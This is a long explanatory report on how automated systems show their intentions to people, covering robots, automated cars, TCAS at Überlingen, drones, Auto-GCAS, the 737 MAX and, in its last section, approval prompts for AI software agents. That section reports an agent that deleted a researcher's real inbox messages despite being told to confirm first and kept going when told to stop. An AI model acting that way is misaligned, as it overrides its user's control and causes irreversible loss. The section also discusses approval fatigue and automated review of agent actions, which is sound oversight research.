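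The experiments that Pascher and colleagues review favour putting the signal near where the person has to act. LeMasurier and colleagues compared several ways for a humanoid robot to signal that it was about to start moving. The signal people found most noticeable and least confusing was a ring of lights on the robot's arm, close to the shared workspace. Koay and colleagues studied a robot that guides people with hearing loss and found that head movements got people to follow it more successfully than a flashing strip did.

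People can feel vibration even when it is noisy or they are facing the other way. Che and colleagues compared a robot that used legible motion alone with one that also vibrated the person's wristband when it began to avoid them. The wristband made the robot's intentions clearer, reduced people's effort and increased their trust. Mullen and colleagues got better results from vibration and augmented reality together than from either alone. The combination makes sense because vibration gets a person's attention and the image then shows them what to look at.

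Better signals do not guarantee fewer collisions. Aubert and colleagues put small screens on storage bins to show which one a robot would reach into next. The screens alone did not significantly reduce how often the person and robot got in each other's way, but combining screens with robot movement did better.

A robot can't rely on the wristband to signal to bystanders. A sensible design would use the robot's movement as the main signal, add a projected arrow or familiar indicator for turns, and reserve sound for people who are about to enter its path and haven't noticed it. If the robot beeps all day, people who work near it will stop listening. This design is inferred from separate experiments, and no study in the review tested the whole combination.

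### External displays on automated vehicles

Pedestrians sometimes settle who goes first by exchanging a look or a wave with the driver. An automated car may have no driver, or its driver may be reading. Carmakers and researchers have therefore proposed external displays that show people outside the car what it is going to do. Li and colleagues summarise Dey's taxonomy of these displays, which includes messages that the car is yielding, driving on, standing still or about to move. The messages can appear on the car, the road, roadside equipment or the pedestrian's phone.

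The main argument against these displays is that the car's movement already shows what it will do. Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians in Britain, Germany and Greece. Hand gestures, flashed headlights and horns were rare. Pedestrians questioned afterwards said they relied more on what the vehicle did than on signals from the driver.

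Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017), in *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, put displays on the front of a van and had people decide when to cross. The displays made little difference, because people relied mostly on the van's distance and speed, as they do with ordinary traffic.

Braking is hard to see at first, which limits its usefulness as a signal. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop. After half a second it is still travelling at about 45 km/h. A light that comes on with the brakes could alert a pedestrian to the braking a second or two before they would be sure of it from the car's motion.

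The car can also brake more legibly. If it starts braking at the same point but decelerates at 4 m/s², it slows more noticeably and stops 8 metres short of the crossing. Harder braking is worse for the passengers and the driver behind, so this is the same tradeoff as the robot's swing to the right.

A pedestrian who wants to walk in front of a stationary robotaxi cannot use its movement to tell whether it is waiting for them, for a passenger or for a gap in the traffic. The case for a display is therefore stronger here than at an ordinary crossing, where most experiments take place.

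### When the display is wrong

A display that signals a car will yield puts people who trust it in danger if the car doesn't stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022). Sixty people each made 50 crossing decisions in a room with virtual traffic on its walls. On some trials a display lit up when the car was yielding, and people trusted the car more when the display was lit. They also crossed earlier if the light came on a second before the car began to slow than if it came on a second after.

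On two trials the display lit up but the car did not yield. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road. The display's usual timing, before or after the car braked, made no significant difference. Participants' trust fell sharply afterwards.

A very low error rate may therefore not be low enough. As an invented example, suppose a city has 3,000 automated cars, each yields to 100 pedestrians a day, and the display is wrong once in 100,000 times. The cars would then give three wrong signals a day. If people responded as they did in the experiment, about one person a day would step in front of a car that wasn't stopping. People may well be more careful on a street than in a simulator, where a mistake can't injure them.

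Engineers can reduce this risk by linking the display to the brakes, so that it can come on only when the car is slowing. Pedestrians would lose the extra second of notice that made them cross earlier. That loss seems acceptable, because the car's plan to yield can still change before it brakes, and a pedestrian who had seen the display would then be acting on outdated information.

### Several people and several cars

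Pascher and colleagues note that external displays on vehicles mostly show either the car's state, such as "yielding", or advice to the pedestrian. Advice is riskier when more people are present. If a car displays "Walk" to someone on the left-hand pavement, a cyclist coming up on the right can read it too. The car may also not detect that a van in the next lane is not going to stop. "Stopping" describes only the car, so it is true for everyone who sees it and does not imply that the van will stop.

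A pedestrian in front of three automated cars has to read three displays, and may assume that one car's signal applies to all three. If only some cars have displays, people may start to think that a car showing no signal won't stop, when it just doesn't have a display. Dey's taxonomy includes messages aimed at one person, at several or at anyone who can see them. A message for one person has to be delivered so that others don't act on it, for example on that person's phone or as a projection at their feet.

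On balance, the experiments support using early, clear braking as the main signal and a display as a supplement. However, Lee and colleagues observed traffic with human drivers, where people could still wave in the few cases where movement wasn't enough. Designers should look for those cases, such as car parks, narrow streets and stationary taxis, and test displays there.

Displays on commercial vehicles have so far been modest. In 2024 Waymo added symbols to its robotaxis' roof domes, including one to show pedestrians that the car is yielding and another to warn cyclists that a passenger may be getting out. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that it had permission to use turquoise marker lights on test cars in California and, from model year 2026, on production cars in Nevada. These lights show that the car is driving itself, so looking to the driver for a nod may be pointless. Pedestrians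 still have to watch the car to find out whether it will stop.

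## Displays for an immediate response

A driver may be reading when the car reaches the limit of its automation, and then has a few seconds to look up, find the hazard and steer. That is too little time to compare many alternatives, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the driver should do when the signal comes.

How a person should respond depends on who is going to act. In a command, the system tells the person what to do, as when a collision-avoidance computer tells a pilot to climb. In a handover, the system returns control and the person has to work out what to do. In an automatic action, the system acts unless the person stops it, as the search drone does when it climbs away from a helicopter. A driver who mistakes a handover for an automatic action will wait for the car to brake instead of braking.

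The table combines practice in the systems described below with some inference about what people can use within seconds.

| Case | What the display must contain | What to leave for a later review | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The action, its direction and how strongly to do it, with feedback on whether the person is doing enough | Rejected alternatives and the calculation behind the choice | A voice that names the action, and a mark on the instrument the person uses to carry it out |
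| Handover | Which controls to take, how long the system will keep going, and where the hazard is | Fault codes and the history of the failure | Sound or vibration to get attention, then a simple picture |
| Automatic action | What the system will do and when, how to stop it, and when it has finished | Sensor data and the method of prediction | A quiet visual cue beforehand, and a voice or sound when the action starts and ends |

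### Collision-avoidance commands in aircraft

Airliners carry a computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how the alerts progress. Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory begins when less than 48 seconds remain. The other aircraft's symbol turns into a solid amber circle, and a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the aircraft and get ready, but they should not manoeuvre yet, because the traffic display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew might move the same way.

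At 35 seconds, the system issues a command called a resolution advisory. The amber circle becomes a red square, and the voice says "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". Green and red arcs on the vertical speed dial show which rates of climb or descent will avoid the other aircraft. The pilots should react immediately and reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking the air traffic controller. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The system can later call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

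The arcs appear on the instrument pilots use to carry out the command, so they can see at once whether they are climbing fast enough. The display omits the reason for choosing a climb over a descent, because pilots would not have time to use it.

Even a short command can fail if it doesn't specify a direction. TCAS used to announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly, and some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 of the software replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

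### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS displays. The timeline comes from the German accident investigation bureau's (BFU) *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and the FAA's case study.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
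|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down just as its TCAS announces "Climb, climb". The Boeing's TCAS announces "Descend, descend" |
| 33 | A pilot behind the Tupolev's commander points out the climb command. The instructor in charge replies that the controller is guiding them down |
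| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is descending on a TCAS command. The controller is busy at another radar screen |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls for a faster climb. The pilot behind the commander again says that it says to climb |

The Tupolev crew heard and understood the command. Six seconds later, the commander pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the commander pushed forward again. A louder voice or a brighter symbol would not have shown the crew which instruction to follow.

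The Tupolev crew's manuals gave them little help. According to the FAA, the aircraft's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control in one place, but in another told pilots to follow it even when it contradicted the controller. The Boeing's manual was clear, and its crew obeyed TCAS. Each crew followed its own procedures, so both aircraft descended.

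Missing information made matters worse. The Tupolev's display did not show that the Boeing's crew had a command to descend, and the controller's screen showed neither crew's command. The controller also described the Boeing as at the Tupolev's two o'clock, ahead and to the right, while a pilot on board the Tupolev could see it on the left.

Extra displays could fill these gaps, but a crew would still have to choose between a controller and a computer in about half a minute. The International Civil Aviation Organization addressed this in November 2003 with a rule that resolution advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that German investigators asked for this change, as did Japanese investigators after a near-collision between two airliners in 2001.

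The Boeing's response also shows that a time budget can be too short. The system's designers had allowed five seconds in total. The pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the command, but the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute.

### Informing, suggesting or directing a drone pilot

A drone pilot on the ground can't look out of the window for other aircraft, so the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, which combines sensors, alerts and a traffic display. *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of display. An informative display shows the hazard and leaves the pilot to work out a manoeuvre. A suggestive display shows a range of manoeuvres that would or wouldn't work. A directive display recommends a specific manoeuvre.

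The pilots had to keep the drone "well clear" of other aircraft. Roughly, they failed if the drone and another aircraft were within 450 feet of each other vertically, were going to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and were less than 35 seconds from coming that close. Response time ran from the first alert until the pilot had sent the final manoeuvre to the drone.

One NASA simulation compared the three kinds of display directly.

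| Display | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Informative | 21 s |
| Suggestive, with an arrow for testing headings | 20 s |
| Directive | 16 s |
| Suggestive and directive together | 16 s |

Pilots lost separation about two and a half times as often with the informative or suggestive display as with the combined one. The differences in losses and response times were not significant, although the difference in response times came close. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016) state in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* that directive recommendations significantly reduced losses in this earlier work, which contradicts Shively and Fern's summary. But in an Air Force study that Shively and Fern mention, pilots responded fastest with a suggestive display, though again the difference was not significant. The advantage of directive guidance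 is therefore unproven for this task.

The next simulation tested a better suggestive design with 16 military drone pilots. Coloured bands around the drone's symbol marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. Pilots lost separation in 9% of encounters with information alone, 4% with the arrow, 3% with plain yellow bands, and none with bands whose appearance also showed how serious each conflict would be. Mueller and colleagues found that pilots had significantly fewer losses with the banded displays than with the other two, and the losses were shorter and less severe.

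A display can contain the right information and still take too long to use. The arrow and the severity bands used the same calculation, but the pilot had to swing the arrow round to find out which headings were safe, while the bands showed every heading at once.

Pilots also responded more slowly when they had to agree the manoeuvre with a controller, taking about 24 seconds compared with about 14 when the alert required immediate action. Agreeing in advance that a pilot may manoeuvre first and report afterwards could therefore save more time than the directive display did.

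In a smaller study, ten pilots responded to TCAS commands in 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 seconds for the most urgent detect-and-avoid warnings. The commands also came when a collision was closer, so their wording may explain only part of the difference. Some pilots disobeyed because TCAS cannot detect aircraft without transponders, and the commanded manoeuvre might have taken them towards one. Suggestive bands let pilots combine the software's warning with knowledge like this, if there is time. NASA's results supported making guidance bands a minimum requirement for these displays.

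### Takeover requests in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways while the driver does something else. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation sets out how these systems must prompt the driver to take over.

The request must start with a visual signal and either a sound or a haptic signal, such as vibration. It must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within four seconds it has to become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a haptic signal. Any film playing on the car's own screen has to stop. The car keeps driving during the request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a controlled stop called a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. When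 a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must start early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help. Regulators revise these rules, so a team has to check the version that governs its car's approval.

In experiments, most drivers need less than ten seconds to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds, with averages for different experimental conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, and slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They also responded faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, as one would expect of someone who isn't looking at the dashboard.

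Practice also makes drivers faster. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, gave their participants two practice requests because earlier research had found that response times drop considerably after the first and second. A driver who has not had a request for months may be slower than the laboratory average.

Drivers can respond quickly but poorly. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Drivers take longer when there is no urgency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton recorded times between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing dangerous was happening. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat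 and colleagues found that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Some hazards leave no time for a handover. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so an obstacle detected at 200 metres is 5.5 seconds away. A car that brakes immediately at 5 m/s² stops in about 130 metres. If it hands over to a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, it travels another 98 metres before braking and hits the obstacle. The car therefore has to brake on its own and tell the driver it is doing so. Regulation 157 requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

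A takeover request should indicate which controls the driver needs and, where possible, direct their eyes to the hazard. The display can show a camera fault code later. An early warning of an automation limit, as in the bend example, can give the driver more time, but the system must still issue the takeover request.

In Andersson and Othman's study, 33 participants watched videos of a ground robot carrying supplies while a drone scouted ahead, and some received takeover requests. When the drone's view conflicted with the robot's sensors, participants were more likely to take control, but their decisions did not take significantly longer. The drone's images could be out of date because the scene might have changed before the robot arrived, so Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference between the two views. For handovers, a designer could label the drone's image "earlier view",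 which an operator can use without doing arithmetic.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

A fighter pilot who has lost consciousness in a steep turn cannot obey a command or accept a handover. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) therefore steers the aircraft away from the ground automatically. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

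*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying in the 1998 test aircraft, describes a simple display. Two chevrons appeared on the head-up display five seconds before the system took over and moved towards each other as the time ran out. When their points met, a flashing symbol appeared, a voice said "Fly-up! Fly-up!", and the aircraft rolled. After the climb, the voice said "You got it!" If the aircraft was too slow to climb, the voice added "Power! Power!", because the pilot still controlled the throttle.

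The pilot can see from the moving gap how near the recovery is, without reading a number. Pulling up early makes the recovery unnecessary. The test pilot removed the chevrons before one low-level run because even this small cue could be distracting when the aircraft was continually close to the ground.

An automatic action needs a stop control that a person can find at once but is unlikely to trigger by accident. At first, pilots could always override the recovery by moving the stick. Tests showed that overriding in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude, so the engineers blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. Pilots could still pull up harder, and could stop the system with a switch or a deliberate push of 19 pounds on the stick.

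In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system's actions. The researchers also raise the possibility that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. They did not test whether anyone would do this, and test pilots may differ from ordinary squadron pilots.

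The system has since saved lives in service. Air Combat Command describes an F-16 that recovered itself less than four seconds before impact while its student pilot was unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a manufacturer's page from about 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. These rescues support automating the recovery, but they provide little evidence about the chevrons, because an unconscious pilot cannot see them.

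A display can also help a conscious operator by showing that no action is necessary. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), researchers removed a visual alert from the screens of people remotely supervising an automated vehicle. These operators became more likely to intervene, although the researchers had expected them to miss more occasions when they should step in. The paper suggests that clear feedback about the system's state counteracts the pressure to act. For the search drone, "Climbing clear of helicopter" could have the same effect, although a falsely reassuring message would be dangerous.

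### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to improve handling when the nose was unusually high. It relied on one of two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose for up to about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

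No light, message or voice announced that MCAS was acting. A wheel beside the pilots' knees turned as the tail moved, but it also turned during normal flight. The pilots in the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, had not learned from the aircraft's manuals that the system existed. The same false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, as well as warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several alerts about consequences of the fault but none about the action they needed to stop.

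The captain of Flight 610 countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times. Switches that would have cut off the tail's electric motor were within reach. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had used them and landed safely. A message such as "Automatic nose-down trim: use cutout switches" would have shown the pilots what the automation was doing and how to stop it.

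The second crash showed that a message alone might not have been enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about MCAS and used the cutout switches, but at high speed they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand to raise the nose. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again. After using a stop control, a person must still be able to recover from what the system has already done.

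The designers had also assumed an unrealistic response from pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. A US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high.

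### Reasons when people are in a hurry

These emergencies leave little room for explanations, but reasons can still be useful when time is short. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to judge each recommendation in a vehicle-selection task like those in the plan-approval experiments.

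Participants who had only 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload than those who had longer. Displaying more of the software's reasoning improved accuracy at both time limits and raised trust and ratings of usability. But it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit, because the extra information still took time to process.

Participants were choosing between plans in a hurry, but nothing was about to crash, they were waiting for the advice, and they didn't have to carry out a manoeuvre afterwards. The result supports keeping brief, well-organised reasons in the display when people have 12 seconds to decide, but it doesn't show whether any reason helps in the four seconds before a drone climbs. A single word such as "helicopter" is probably safe to include in that shorter time, because it directs attention as well as explaining the climb.

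### False alarms

The earlier a system predicts danger, the less certain its prediction tends to be and the more false alarms it raises. Because dangerous encounters are rare, most alerts can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. In an invented example, a drone encounters other aircraft 1,000 times and would collide in 10 of those encounters. Its software detects all 10 and gives a false alarm in 3% of the other 990. The operator receives about 40 alerts, and only one in four is real. If the software waits longer and gives false alarms in 0.5% of harmless encounters, two alerts in three are real, but the operator has less time to respond.

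Auto-GCAS avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers decided when it should act. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The developers concluded that pilots would accept a recovery that started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Earlier systems relied on the pilot to respond to warnings, and false alarms led pilots to switch them off. In the interviews by Lyons and colleagues, avoiding false alarms was the main source of trust.

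Graded alerts can give a person early notice without demanding action each time. The NASA system first announced "Traffic, monitor", then "Traffic, avoid" when the pilot needed to change course, and finally "Traffic, maneuver now". Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) explain in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* that the caution and warning levels indicate how soon the pilot must act. An early alert can therefore prove unnecessary without having made the pilot change course.

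Researchers disagree about how far false alarms make people ignore real ones. In a laboratory study, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), false alarms made people respond less to alerts and rely less on the system when it was silent, while missed alarms mainly reduced that reliance. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no clear sign that controllers had started ignoring the real ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and often notice a conflict before the alert sounds. People with no other view of the danger are less able to tell which alerts matter, so the laboratory result may be a better guide to how they will respond.

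### Whether a bare command invites blind compliance

A command given without reasons gives the person little chance to notice when it is wrong. This is a serious objection because sensors fail and software has incomplete information. Training people to obey immediately could also make them obey a command that leads to an accident.

The German investigators reply, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, that TCAS allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. The commands to the two aircraft are coordinated, so a pilot who disobeys may cancel the protection that the other crew gets by obeying, as happened at Überlingen. Checking also takes time needed for the manoeuvre.

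There is also a statistical argument for obeying commands. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are wrong. A pilot who obeys them all makes 10 errors. A pilot who judges each one in a hurry might miss 5 of the wrong commands and reject 3% of the right ones, about 30, making about 35 errors. If 200 of the 1,000 commands were wrong, the same pilot would miss 100 of them and reject 24 right ones, making 124 errors compared with 200 for obedience. These figures are invented, and they count all errors as equally harmful, but they show that a bare command makes sense only when the system is more reliable than a hurried person's judgement of it.

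Commands can have exceptions. International rules, for example, tell pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, such as by flying it into terrain. Such exceptions work best when pilots have learned them beforehand and can see at a glance from another instrument when they apply. If wrong commands are more common, or the person often has information that the software lacks, suggestive bands are safer than a single direction. Approval prompts in software raise a related problem, because people may agree to them automatically, but they usually have time to read them.

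The reasons the display omits should still be available afterwards. A pilot who obeyed a mistaken command needs to learn why it was mistaken, and so do the engineers who decide whether future pilots should obey the same command.

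## Plans, progress messages and approval requests in AI software agents

A pilot has seconds to obey a climb command, but a program that needs approval to delete a folder will usually wait hours for a response. Many such programs are now agents built on a language model, an AI system trained to generate text. Developers connect the model to tools that run code, browse the web or operate a computer, and the model carries out a task by generating one command after another.

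AI software agents seldom have a route that a display could draw, so their intent appears mostly as text. They can act faster than anyone can read, and they revise their plans as results come in. Some of their steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text for the model to interpret. A dependable approval request needs separate software that blocks the action until someone answers.

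Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company event to a new date. Three devices can show what it intends to do.

| Device | Example | Task it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown before work begins | "1. Move the venue booking. 2. Draft a notice. 3. Email 200 guests" | Planning |
| Progress message | "Booking moved to 14 May. Drafting the notice next" | Near-term anticipation, if it names the next step |
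| Approval request | "Send this notice to 200 guests?" | Planning, for a single step |

When an agent asks for approval to email a notice, it waits for the answer, so the user has time to read the notice and check the guest list. The request doesn't call for an immediate response just because the answer is yes or no. The user has to respond immediately if the request expires after ten seconds, or if the agent doesn't ask and the user sees it about to email the wrong list. The user then needs a stop button that works at once.

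### Editing the plan

Letting people edit a plan before work begins can make a good plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a study in which 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

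Editing clearly helped with one task, in which the user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one. Editing raised the share of people who got the right result from zero to 10–13%. On the three tasks whose plans were already perfect, editing lowered their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when participants could neither edit the plan nor check actions, 47% when they could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only check actions, and 56% when they could do both. These differences were not reliable, and taking part in both stages increased mental load.

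Participants also said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. The table covers the group that could not intervene.

| Task | Plan quality, out of 5 | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
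| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Most people trusted every plan, including the one that never worked. He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead users, and the results of the currency task support this. Their scoring is less convincing for two of the other tasks. They counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan had a flaw, although the payment usually went through. They counted trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the trip almost always came out wrong. Newer models make different errors, so these percentages probably won't apply to them.

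Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than requests, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, because a user may also reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want.

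Another drawback of editing a plan before work begins is that the user hasn't seen any results yet. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface in which a scientist and an agent plan and carry out the work together in a shared document, which shows who is responsible for each step and how far the work has got. Because planning and execution alternate, the scientist can change step 4 after seeing what step 3 produced. This suits plans that change during the work, though it takes more of the user's time than a single approval. It may also depend on users knowing the subject well, as scientists do but He and colleagues' participants may not have.

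### Progress messages

An agent that works silently leaves the user wondering whether it has understood the request or is still running. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared an in-car assistant working silently with one giving regular updates. Forty-five employees of a car company each gave it eight requests, such as driving to a contact whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery ran low.

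One version acknowledged the request, then gave no updates before the full result. The other spoke and displayed an update every five seconds, followed by a shorter summary. Both took 26 seconds for a three-step request and 45 seconds for a six-step one. Participants made half the requests while parked and half while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

On the longer requests, people rated the silent version's speed 3.62 out of 7 and the talking version's 4.97, although the two took equally long. Updates also raised trust by about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Workload fell by about 4 points out of 100, mainly because people were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the interruptions to increase it.

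In interviews, participants wanted plenty of detail at first and less as the assistant proved reliable. They wanted more detail again when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. Some preferred a single summary while listening to a podcast, and many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

The assistant followed a script and made no mistakes, and all four measures were participants' own ratings. The experiment therefore shows that people liked the updates, but not whether they would have noticed the assistant choosing the wrong contact. Higher trust is also not clearly a benefit here, because both versions were equally reliable.

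Most of the updates reported status, such as what the assistant had found or was checking. To help the user anticipate what the assistant will do, a message has to name the next important step while the user can still change it. "Found Lukas Bergheim in Ulm. Setting the route there next" gives the driver a chance to object. A wrong route is easy to correct later, so the assistant can carry on while it speaks, but it should pause before sending an email.

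Updates every five seconds would be useless to someone who returns to a long job after lunch. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, in which top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. The Next Web reports OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex. Requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold, probably in large part because the number of active users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026.

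If people supervise an agent by interrupting it, the display has to help them decide when to interrupt. An agent that acts every five seconds would produce 480 log entries in 40 minutes. A more useful summary would show the current step, the next irreversible step, and any departure from the approved plan, with the full log available on request. This design is an inference, because the experiment with the in-car assistant covered only jobs of less than a minute.

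### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user for approval, but an automated reviewer examined them instead and approved 713.

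Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testing software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Such a decline would still be expected if prompts wear people down.

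Divided attention is a problem as well as fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent. A programmer trying to fix a fault before a deadline will be thinking about the fault when the prompt appears. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. Software that treats every click on "allow" as a lasting preference could therefore infer preferences that users don't have.

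Many users respond to approval prompts by turning them off. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing every command that runs a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Asking less often

Asking for approval of more actions can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, without human participants. A rough calculation using the catch rates from Anthropic's testers illustrates why.

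Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If it asks for approval of every action, the reviewer is tired for most of the session and catches about 5% of the dangerous ones, or 0.5 on average. If software instead selects 50 actions for review, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 17% of those, the average rises to 1.4. Selecting requests nearly triples the number caught, but the result is still poor because it does not make up for people approving prompts without thinking.

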